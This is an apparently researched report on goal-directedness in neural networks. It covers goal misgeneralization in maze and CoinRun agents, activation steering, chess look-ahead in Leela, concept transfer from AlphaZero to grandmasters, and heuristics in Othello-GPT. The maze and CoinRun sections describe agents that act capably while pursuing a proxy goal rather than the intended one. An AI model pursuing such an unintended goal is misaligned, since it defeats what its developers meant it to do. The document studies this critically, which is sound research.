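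Turner did not accept that the shards would give way to one goal. He argued that a shard such as "go home" or "make people happy" is already general enough to guide planning in new places, so an agent does not need a unified goal there. He regarded utility as a context-dependent measure for making trade-offs, and he asked what merging would mean for a network with one shard for diamonds and another for ice cream. Ruthenis replied that these two would not merge, but that the agent would settle on an exchange rate between them and look for plans with the highest weighted sum. He conceded that a shard might be satisfied with a fixed amount, say a thousand ice creams, but expected the agent then to maximize its chance of getting them. A "unified goal" can now mean a weighted list of separate wants, and much of the disagreement is about whether the weights stay fixed across contexts. That can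 be measured, and experiments that train separate habits into a model and then look for one aim behind them address it more directly than the thought experiment can.

The two views lead to different approaches to making AI safe. Turner asked why a shard that values people would ever bid for a plan in which people die. If shards keep their influence, one strong shard of this kind could block such plans. Ruthenis thought that in an advanced agent the planner's interpretation of the shards would matter more than their bids. The planner might decide that people were only an instance of something more abstract, and replace them with another. He therefore proposed to train an agent just until its planner forms, remove all its heuristics, and connect the planner directly to the agent's own concept of human values or of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). This would discard the knowledge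 in the heuristics, including when to wake up at night, and it requires a way to distinguish the heuristics, world-model and planner inside a network, which Ruthenis did not have.

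## A maze-solving network that sometimes ignores the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. At each step, the network receives a 64×64-pixel picture of the maze and moves the mouse up, down, left or right, or keeps it still. It has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current picture. Only reaching the cheese earns a reward, and doing so ends the episode. The most closely studied network was trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze. When researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes walked past the turning that led to it, towards an empty corner.

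### Capable, but heading for the wrong place

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the mouse still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the cheese. If the mouse missed the cheese because it kept bumping into walls, that would be a failure of capability.

To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of a path τ that the agent took:

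p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over fixed policies d

The first explanation treats the path as an attempt to maximize some reward, and the second treats it as the output of some mechanical policy. η is the prior probability of each candidate. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and, on average, the first explanation makes its paths more likely than the second does. In a grid small enough to compute these probabilities, a policy that kept walking to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost from any other start. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the maze, the label of goal misgeneralization is based on watching the mouse.

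This definition concerns only behaviour. A network with only the rule "at a fork, take the branch that leads up and to the right" could count as having the goal of reaching the corner, and Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not show a search process inside the network. In this report's terms, the corner might be only an implicit goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the maze task to a 2019 idea of Evan Hubinger's. Two cues, the sight of cheese and a place in the maze, always occur together during training. Langosco and colleagues also tried the task with two visual cues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so colour had counted for more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*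 (2026) uses a more systematic version, with goals in three colours and four shapes and, in some mazes, a second object that doesn't affect reward.

Breaking the link between the cues during training helps, sometimes quickly. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin normally sits at the far right, agents learn to run right and often skip a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also coped with coins placed anywhere in it. In the maze, however, Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

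The CoinRun experiments also show that inferring an agent's goal from its critic can lead to wrong predictions about its behaviour. The training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The critic gave its highest values beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, so the researchers made the wall permeable. If the actor had been seeking the positions the critic valued most, the agent would have stopped at the wall, but it ran through in all 114 cases.

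### Cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network trained on the 5×5 region to find out what determines where the mouse goes. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

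Anyone who always guessed "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, was right in 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted on. It used three distances:

- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps along the path
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

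The larger each distance, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. Most of the information comes from the first distance, which is how far the cheese has moved from where it used to be. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, whereas dropping either of the others lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point.

The third distance, the straight-line distance to the cheese, matters most for theory. An agent that planned its route and preferred earlier rewards would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, but not to its straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance still helped to predict the choice after they controlled for path length, and concluded that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The two distances are strongly correlated (0.886), so their separate effects are hard to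 estimate. The weight on straight-line distance is negative in the regression on three distances but positive in the appendix's regression on six. In thirteen networks trained on regions of different sizes, its weight was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, while the other two distances had negative weights in every network. In a separate analysis, Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, rated the evidence for the influence of straight-line distance as weak and for the other two as strong.

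Even so, it is hard to describe the behaviour as the network learning one goal in place of another. One commenter pointed out that "go to the top-right corner" would not have earned full reward in training, since the cheese could be on any free square of the 5×5 region and a mouse that stopped in the corner would usually miss it. The network had to respond to the cheese as well as tend towards the region. These two tendencies don't fully explain its behaviour, because in some mazes the mouse ends up at neither the cheese nor the corner.

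### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid over the maze, for 32,768 values in total. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels while moving the cheese and found eleven whose pattern moved with it. Channel 55, for example, is positive where the cheese is and mostly negative elsewhere.

To test whether the rest of the network uses this information, they replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a second maze. If the channels convey only the position of the cheese, swapping between mazes with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, however different the walls are. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was not.

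The channels therefore influence the choice, mostly by carrying the position of the cheese. The 11% shows that they also carry something else. The 60% of cases where false information about the cheese changed nothing are harder to interpret. Sometimes the old and new positions presumably lay in the same direction, and sometimes the mouse was heading for the corner anyway.

A comparison in the paper's appendix is less favourable. It measures the average change in move probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes, and adds eleven randomly chosen channels as a control.

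| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect when the cheese is elsewhere. But they also disturb behaviour more than the random channels when the cheese has not moved, which should not happen if they carried only its position. Mini and colleagues admit the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts and suggest they had picked unusually influential channels. The measure also averages over many corridor squares with only one sensible move, so it could easily hide large changes at a few forks.

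### Moving the target from inside

If later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, writing a false position into it should change where the mouse goes. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations alone. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation. In other mazes it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

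They measured success by the probability of the moves on the shortest path to the target. For a path of t steps they took the geometric mean,

P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · π_t)^(1/t)

where π_i is the probability of the correct move at step i, so that long and short paths can be compared. With the cheese removed from the maze, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares in 13×13 mazes. Editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These look like high scores, but they are probabilities per step. On a ten-step path with 0.647 at every step, the mouse would walk straight to the target about 1.3% of the time, and with 0.695 about 2.6% of the time. (It could still get there with a detour.) Squares far from the route between the starting point and the top-right corner were the hardest to reach, although the edits raised the probability at every distance.

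Placing real cheese on the target square steered the mouse there better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of responding to cheese that do not pass through the eleven channels. This makes the knowledge harder to find, because a researcher who had steered the mouse by editing channel 55 could easily have stopped there and missed the rest.

In another set of experiments, the researchers used every channel at that layer. They recorded the activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and subtracted one set from the other to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn off towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They built a "top-right vector" in a similar way from two versions of a maze, one altered so that the mouse could get further up into the corner. Adding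 that vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector together produced both effects.

### Is the preference stored anywhere?

Mini and colleagues write that the network contains "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". The evidence supports "redundant" and "distributed" well and "retargetable" partly, but whether the representations are of a goal is more doubtful. One reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. Editing the channel would then be like misleading someone about which drawer holds their keys, which changes where they look but not what they want.

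The project team replied that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place, and that place depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. Motivation has to be built from parts that are not themselves motivated, so it is unsurprising that a single part looks like a mere record of position. On this reading, which is shard theory's, one set of computations in the network pulls towards the cheese and another towards the corner, and the layout of the maze determines how strongly each pulls. One of the team added that channels 42 and 88, which both track the cheese, seem to encourage the mouse to pursue it under slightly different conditions. Channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze. Different conditions for each channel would make the pull towards cheese a bundle of heuristics that share a target.

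The other reading is that the channels hold an input feature, which later layers use as they were trained to. The results with the cheese vector favour this reading. If the vector held a desire for cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is, but a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector usually makes the mouse behave as if the cheese were invisible. The input-feature reading would also explain why adding the vector does nothing, since detecting the cheese more strongly makes little difference to a network that already detects it.

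The top-right vector looks more like a preference. It often transfers between mazes, and the team suspected that it raises the priority of reaching the corner. But it was made from two mazes that differ in how far up the mouse can go, so it may equally well represent the presence of an attractive square. Another reader proposed that the mouse values going up, going right and finding cheese in fixed proportions, and that the vector changes what the mouse believes about the maze. Fixed weights would also make the mouse go to near cheese more often than to far cheese. The effect of straight-line distance could have been evidence against this proposal, because a planner with fixed weights should measure distance in steps, but it is the weakest of the three effects.

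Channel 55 meets part of the definition of an explicit goal representation. Later layers use it, and when its content changes, the mouse takes different turns to suit the new target. The robot arm, with its single rule, could not adapt this way when someone wrote "near" into its input. But the channel can only specify a place. Nobody has found a variable that could be switched to make the mouse seek the corner instead of the cheese, or to make it stop seeking cheese it can still see. The test used on the rats cannot be run here either, because no input to this network could make the cheese lose its value. The preference probably lies in the weights of later layers, spread over the many places where they combine the position of the cheese with the layout of the maze.

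*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later analysis, narrows the search somewhat by examining channels that show a path. The path leads to the cheese when the cheese is inside the familiar 5×5 region, but often leads to the corner when it is outside. These channels seem to reflect the outcome of the network's choice between cheese and corner, or an intermediate step, so the layers that feed them are a sensible place to look for how the choice is made.

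*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the work of Mini and colleagues to an agent that has several things to collect. The agent's channels did not specialize in particular targets. Strongly negative activations marked the regions of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected what was there. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of rarely active features, learned the same encoding, so the lack of specialization apparently doesn't depend on how the activations are divided up. Adding the same amount to every activation in one channel redirected the agent completely. Because this addition is the same at every position, it cannot work by placing a target somewhere new, as the edit to channel 55 does. It could change which target the agent prefers, or it could make some targets look already collected.

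### An agent with no goal to edit

One researcher tried to find an editable goal in an agent with more varied tasks. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which players gather materials, craft tools and fight monsters. Many tasks depend on others (a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood), so an agent might benefit from keeping track of its current subgoal.

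Linear probes trained on the agent's activations predicted with high accuracy which item it would gather or craft next, which achievement it would complete next, and which square it would interact with. Probes trained on only the raw observation were also highly accurate, because what the agent sees and carries usually makes the next step obvious. The accuracy was therefore not evidence that the agent had an internal goal. When the researcher used the directions found by the probes to steer the agent, it did not pursue the corresponding goals.

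Changing weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent, each on a single reward, such as killing cows or making torches, while penalizing large changes to the weights. He then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make it perform as well as the retrained copy. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped with those for hunting skeletons. An agent given two transplants mostly pursued both aims.

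He interpreted this as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals, since he found no common slot into which any goal could be written. That seems right. The transplants show that a small change is enough to redirect the agent, but they don't show that the original agent kept its goals in those weights. The new behaviour came from further training, and the penalty had encouraged that training to concentrate its changes.

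Other networks do represent subgoals. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a six-layer transformer learned to predict the behaviour of agents moving between places in a grid world. The data didn't include the agents' destinations, but linear probes could recover them from the later layers. Knowing where an agent is going makes its next moves easier to predict, whereas a Craftax player can often respond to what is in front of it. The difference in task may matter more than the type of network, since both were transformers.

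### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI language model trained on text. They gave it grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares, written out as text, and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference. The mouse had learned to favour one corner, whereas this agent is given its destination in its instructions and can follow them to a new place.

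The agent also handled a two-stage task, fetching a key to get through a locked door and reaching the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few mistakes overall, but 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often there than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with only about a hundred pairs of runs, the gap could be due to chance.

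Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys are worth having, since games often reward players for collecting them. The detours seem to come from a heuristic that fires when a key is present and interferes with an explicit instruction. One could test this explanation by replacing the key with an object that has no such associations. If the model still made the same detours, the cause would be the presence of any odd object.

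The researchers also probed the model's activations for a map of the grid. A small neural network used as a probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified about 39%. The decoded map usually marked the goal and the agent in roughly the right place, often on several neighbouring squares at once, and it missed many walls. It is unsurprising that the activations contain this information, since the prompt contains the whole grid, and the more powerful probe may have worked out part of the map itself.

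The researchers also tested whether the model acts on this map. Between 37% and 88% of its wrong moves, depending on the number of walls, would have been right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of commitment to the goal. This is plausible for grids with few walls, where the figures are highest. But a random wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map too, so the lower figures are weak evidence for this. Overall, the model's moves also matched the best route on the real grid slightly more often than the best route on the decoded one.

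Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. Using activations recorded before the model reasoned about its move, the probe got the first move right in 40% of cases and the first four in 13%. After the reasoning, the figures were 54% and 9%, and the map was also harder to decode. The model seems to lose some of its rough representation of the route as its choice of the next step becomes clearer. Random guessing would get four moves right 0.4% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes tend to continue in the same direction, and a probe can learn that from its training examples.

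Arghal and colleagues did not test whether editing the map or the plan would change the model's moves to match, and they list causal tests as future work. The devaluation test, which cannot be run on the maze network, would also work on their agent, since one added sentence in the prompt could make the goal square a place to avoid.

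## Chess networks and the concepts taught to grandmasters

Strong chess players often see a good move before they can say why it is good, and then calculate to check it. Engines such as DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero (Leela) divide the work in a similar way. In a single pass through its layers, a neural network gives each legal move in a position a probability and estimates who will win. A separate program uses these numbers to run a Monte Carlo tree search. It explores one line of play after another, favouring moves with a high network probability or that have led to promising positions, and then plays the move it has visited most often.

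Programmers gave the search an explicit goal, which is to find positions with a high estimated chance of winning. If they reversed the sign of that estimate, the search would steer towards defeat, although the network's move probabilities would still pull it towards good moves. Nobody wrote such a goal into the network. It is trained to give a move a higher probability the more often the search visited that move, so it learns to predict the result of a search without running one. This resembles the "compilation" that Anderson described in human learners, except that a program carried out the slow steps.

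### How much skill fits into one pass

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured what the networks can do when the search is switched off. In their tournament, the engines earned these Elo ratings:

| Engine | Move probabilities only | Position values only | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

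AlphaZero's rating is nearly 700 Elo points higher with search than without it. By the usual Elo formula, a player with that advantage would score about 98% against the weaker one.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a 270-million-weight network that plays without searching. They took positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a conventional engine that searches, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning. The network learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates, and it plays the move it scores highest. In blitz games on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorization cannot explain the score. The network makes one pass for each legal move,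 or about thirty per position. Leela's network rates all the moves in a single pass and did almost as well in the tournament.

Such skill can be very different from pursuing an aim, as the training labels show. They gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, however long it would take. Training therefore did not favor a mate in two over a mate in ten, even though a player who keeps putting off the mate never wins.

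Playing strength does not show whether the network relies on stored patterns or works out future moves internally.

### Future moves in Leela's activations

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs that Leela's network calculates ahead with the tree search removed. The network is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can examine or change the activations for one square at a time.

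In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White wins only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network chooses g6 because of the moves that follow, its activations at h4 should influence the choice, even though the rook doesn't reach h4 until two moves later.

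Simple rules of thumb are enough for many chess positions, so the researchers chose puzzles where such rules were likely to fail. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version of it did not. They altered each position slightly, for example by adding one piece, in a way that changed Leela's preference a lot but the weaker network's very little. They then swapped activations from the altered position into Leela's run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time.

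In layer 10, making this swap at the third move's destination lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's destination matter for obvious reasons. The most influential of the other squares lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

The researchers traced the route through attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the destination square of the third move back to that of the first. The researchers set that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections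 together had much less effect.

Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. A "knight head", for example, links squares a knight's move apart. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked information flowing out of its destination square through the rook heads, but left the rook's own route to the square intact. They did the same for the other pieces. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with more than three moves.

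A simple probe given the destination of the first move also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

The probe and the first intervention are also compatible with the network having memorized combinations as units, with "knight to g6, rook to h4" stored as one pattern, instead of looking ahead. Memorization is harder to square with the experiment on the piece heads, which suggests that the network computes what the rook would do once it arrived. Jenner and colleagues do not know the algorithm, and they claim look-ahead only for some positions. The puzzles are also unusual in that the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles.

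They tested whether the network looks ahead along a single line of play, but not whether it compares several lines, as a search would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, identified further heads that take part in look-ahead in the same network. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced Leela's layers with sparser ones that are easier to interpret, and traced recognizable tactical considerations through them. They report that the network reasons in parallel, which is consistent with an output stage that scores each move from its start and end squares. However, the network could work on several moves in parallel without comparing one line against another.

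### Winning moves that the last layers discard

Leela's network may not play the right move even when its look-ahead finds it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each layer directly to the output stage to see which move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. The choices improve with depth, but unevenly. In a tournament between layers, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 at layer 5, was still only 1117 at layer 11, and then jumped to 2268 at the output. In one puzzle, the choices were greedy captures in the early layers, a check at layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12, and finally the winning knight sacrifice.

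In other puzzles, the correct move ranked first in some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 that the network solved. The correct move was a check in 76.9% of the forgotten puzzles and a capture in 77.9%, but the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

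Because early layers favour checks and captures, they could sometimes find the solution without calculating. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The destination of the third move again had an outsized influence, and a probe could again read the third move, with at most 79% accuracy compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last component of the final layer.

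To find out what displaced it, they scored each layer's preferences with formulas for things like king safety and threats, taken from an old version of Stockfish. If a layer gives move m the probability π(m), and the move changes concept c by Δc(m), then the layer's preference for that concept is

Σ π(m) · Δc(m), summed over the legal moves

Early and middle layers favored moves that threatened the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to the player's own safety. The researchers then pushed the activations in layer 13 away from reducing the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

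That figure is weaker evidence than it seems that caution had suppressed solutions the network had already found. On a general set of puzzles, the same push also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. It makes the network play more boldly everywhere, which helps on puzzles because so many of them require a sacrifice. But it recovered forgotten puzzles in that set nearly twice as often (62.4%), so suppression probably explains part of the effect. The push does some harm even on puzzles, where the network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved without it.

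This network seems to resolve conflicts between heuristics by summing their contributions rather than selecting one. Each layer adds to the activations, so a later contribution favouring safety can outweigh an earlier one favouring a sacrifice. This presumably helps most of the time, since caution suits ordinary games.

The network also contains information that it does not use when choosing a move. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it estimated a better outcome from the position after the correct move than from the position after the move it chose. These estimates require an additional pass through the network for each resulting position, which the tree search performs. With enough search, the full engine finds the forgotten solutions.

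### Looking for concepts that people lack

Knowledge in a chess network can be useful to people, who have studied the game for centuries and can check new ideas against an engine. Researchers first looked for ideas that people already had. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Probes could predict many of these concepts accurately. According to the team's 2021 preprint, the concepts became readable at about the same stage of training as AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. However, probes can only find concepts that someone has already labelled.

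Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, dispensed with the labels. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations of one layer, described by a vector v, and used AlphaZero's search to find it. For a given position, the search has a line of play it prefers and others it rejects. If a concept motivates the preferred line, then the positions along that line should contain more of it. Writing z⁺ for the activations on the preferred line and z⁻ for those on a rejected one, they looked for

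the v with the smallest sum of absolute values, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the line

Suppose a layer had three activations, and the second was always higher on the preferred line while the other two varied. A vector with weight on the second alone would meet every condition, and keeping the sum small discourages weight on the other two. A vector of zeros also meets the conditions as printed, so the actual computation presumably requires some minimum gap. Schut and colleagues also compared the preferred line with lines that branch off a move or two later, which rules out many accidental solutions. When a plan was meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

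The researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different best moves, in order to favour advanced knowledge. Many of the resulting vectors still fitted only one position or described something familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two stages.

The researchers first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each vector, they collected other positions where the same inequalities held, called prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For the surviving concepts, 50 rounds of training on a small set of prototypes taught students as much about the concept as 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary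 self-play would have. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on randomly chosen positions than students trained on random positions. Part of the benefit may therefore be that prototypes are good training positions in general, whatever concept they share.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on its own games and on games between grandmasters, and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied in each. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number from human games. This removed a further 27.1%, so about seventeen of every thousand candidates would pass both filters. Because the test compares only games, it might count an idea as novel when grandmasters know it but rarely get the chance to play it.

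### Four grandmasters, before and after

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

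| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain per concept of 0.85 puzzles, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to a net gain of eleven puzzles, it should be at least 0.3, unless they calculated it another way. The improvement would still be unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

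The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Every grandmaster received the instruction, so there is no comparison with players who tried a second batch of puzzles without it. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with four per concept, one batch could easily have been harder. They also acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. A test of this would be to teach a grandmaster one concept and test another. If the score rose just as much, the player would have learned to look for strange moves rather than learned the concept.

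The moves are strange. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, as most textbooks would advise. AlphaZero plays it to g5 first and retreats to e3 only after a pawn attacks it from h6. The detour leaves Black's king exposed by drawing the pawn to h6, though it seems to waste a move. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which would lose if the pawn were still at home. One player went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

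Another puzzle for the same concept has a slow queen move and, later, a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term gain, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. This description is broad enough to fit many good chess games. The researchers concede that the link between the examples is not obvious. Their method produces no written description of a concept, and the grandmasters never saw a label for one. The grandmasters could explain individual moves, such as which squares the queen protects, but this kind of explanation doesn't cover when to look for similar moves.

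The knowledge therefore reached people without anyone having put it into words. The vector is explicit in a limited sense, since a computer running AlphaZero can use it to pick out new examples, but a person can't learn chess by reading a list of numbers. The grandmasters may also have gained procedural knowledge, a readiness to consider certain moves in certain kinds of position. Ruthenis's camper gained three uses by working out the rule behind the alarm, and the study demonstrates only one of them, a form of teaching. Researchers could test whether a concept has become explicit by asking a grandmaster who has learned it to write it down, then giving the text to another who has never seen the puzzles.

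## Othello and addition: many small rules in place of one algorithm

A grandmaster who tries to write down what he learned from AlphaZero may fail because no short statement of it exists. The network may play a whole class of positions well without one general algorithm, by summing the effects of many narrow rules that each cover only part of the class. Researchers call such a collection of rules a bag of heuristics.

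Someone could add 46 and 49 by combining several small rules instead of carrying digits. Two numbers in the forties add up to between 80 and 98. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, which leaves 85 and 95. Two numbers above 45 add up to more than 90, which leaves 95. Each rule applies to many sums, but none gives the answer alone. Someone could also get 95 by carrying digits, which is one procedure for every sum, or by recalling it from a memorized table with a separate entry for each sum, so the answer alone isn't enough to tell which method someone used.

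### A board rebuilt from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's tiles between the new tile and another of the player's own, and the trapped tiles then change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported on Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million weights that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without a picture of the board. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so they contained no strategy to learn. Its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 cases.

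A probe can nevertheless read the board from its activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe works well if it sorts squares into blank, "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "theirs". It works less well with black and white, although the two descriptions are equivalent once you know whose turn it is. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, edited the activations along the directions such probes had found. The network then predicted almost exactly the moves legal on the edited board, so it uses this information. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

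These results might suggest that the network plays through the game move by move, as a person would. In 2024 another group of researchers examined how it computes the board and found narrow rules tied to particular squares. One of them reads:

if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs"

When a player moves to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the move has often trapped those two tiles against a tile on D4, and all four tiles now belong to that player. One neuron in the second layer applies this rule. A neuron in the first layer suppresses that neuron if B4 does not appear earlier in the list of moves.

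The rule doesn't take into account who owned the tiles, and it doesn't carry over to similar rows elsewhere on the board. If the move to A4 flipped a different line, B4 or C4 may still be "mine", and the rule then favors the wrong answer. Later layers correct the error. The probe's reading of a square often swings back and forth through the first five layers, as one would expect if many fallible rules were adding their contributions.

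The network also seems to use separate detectors to decide which moves are legal. The legality rule can be stated in one sentence, but it becomes 1,036 patterns when written out for every square, direction and length of line. In the fifth to seventh layers, single neurons detect 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly, and each neuron detects patterns that make one particular move legal. Removing such a neuron from the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. In the last layer, removing one raised the probability of its move by 15%. The researchers suspect that these late neurons even out the predictions, because random players choose every legal move equally often. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corner squares become legal only later in the game.

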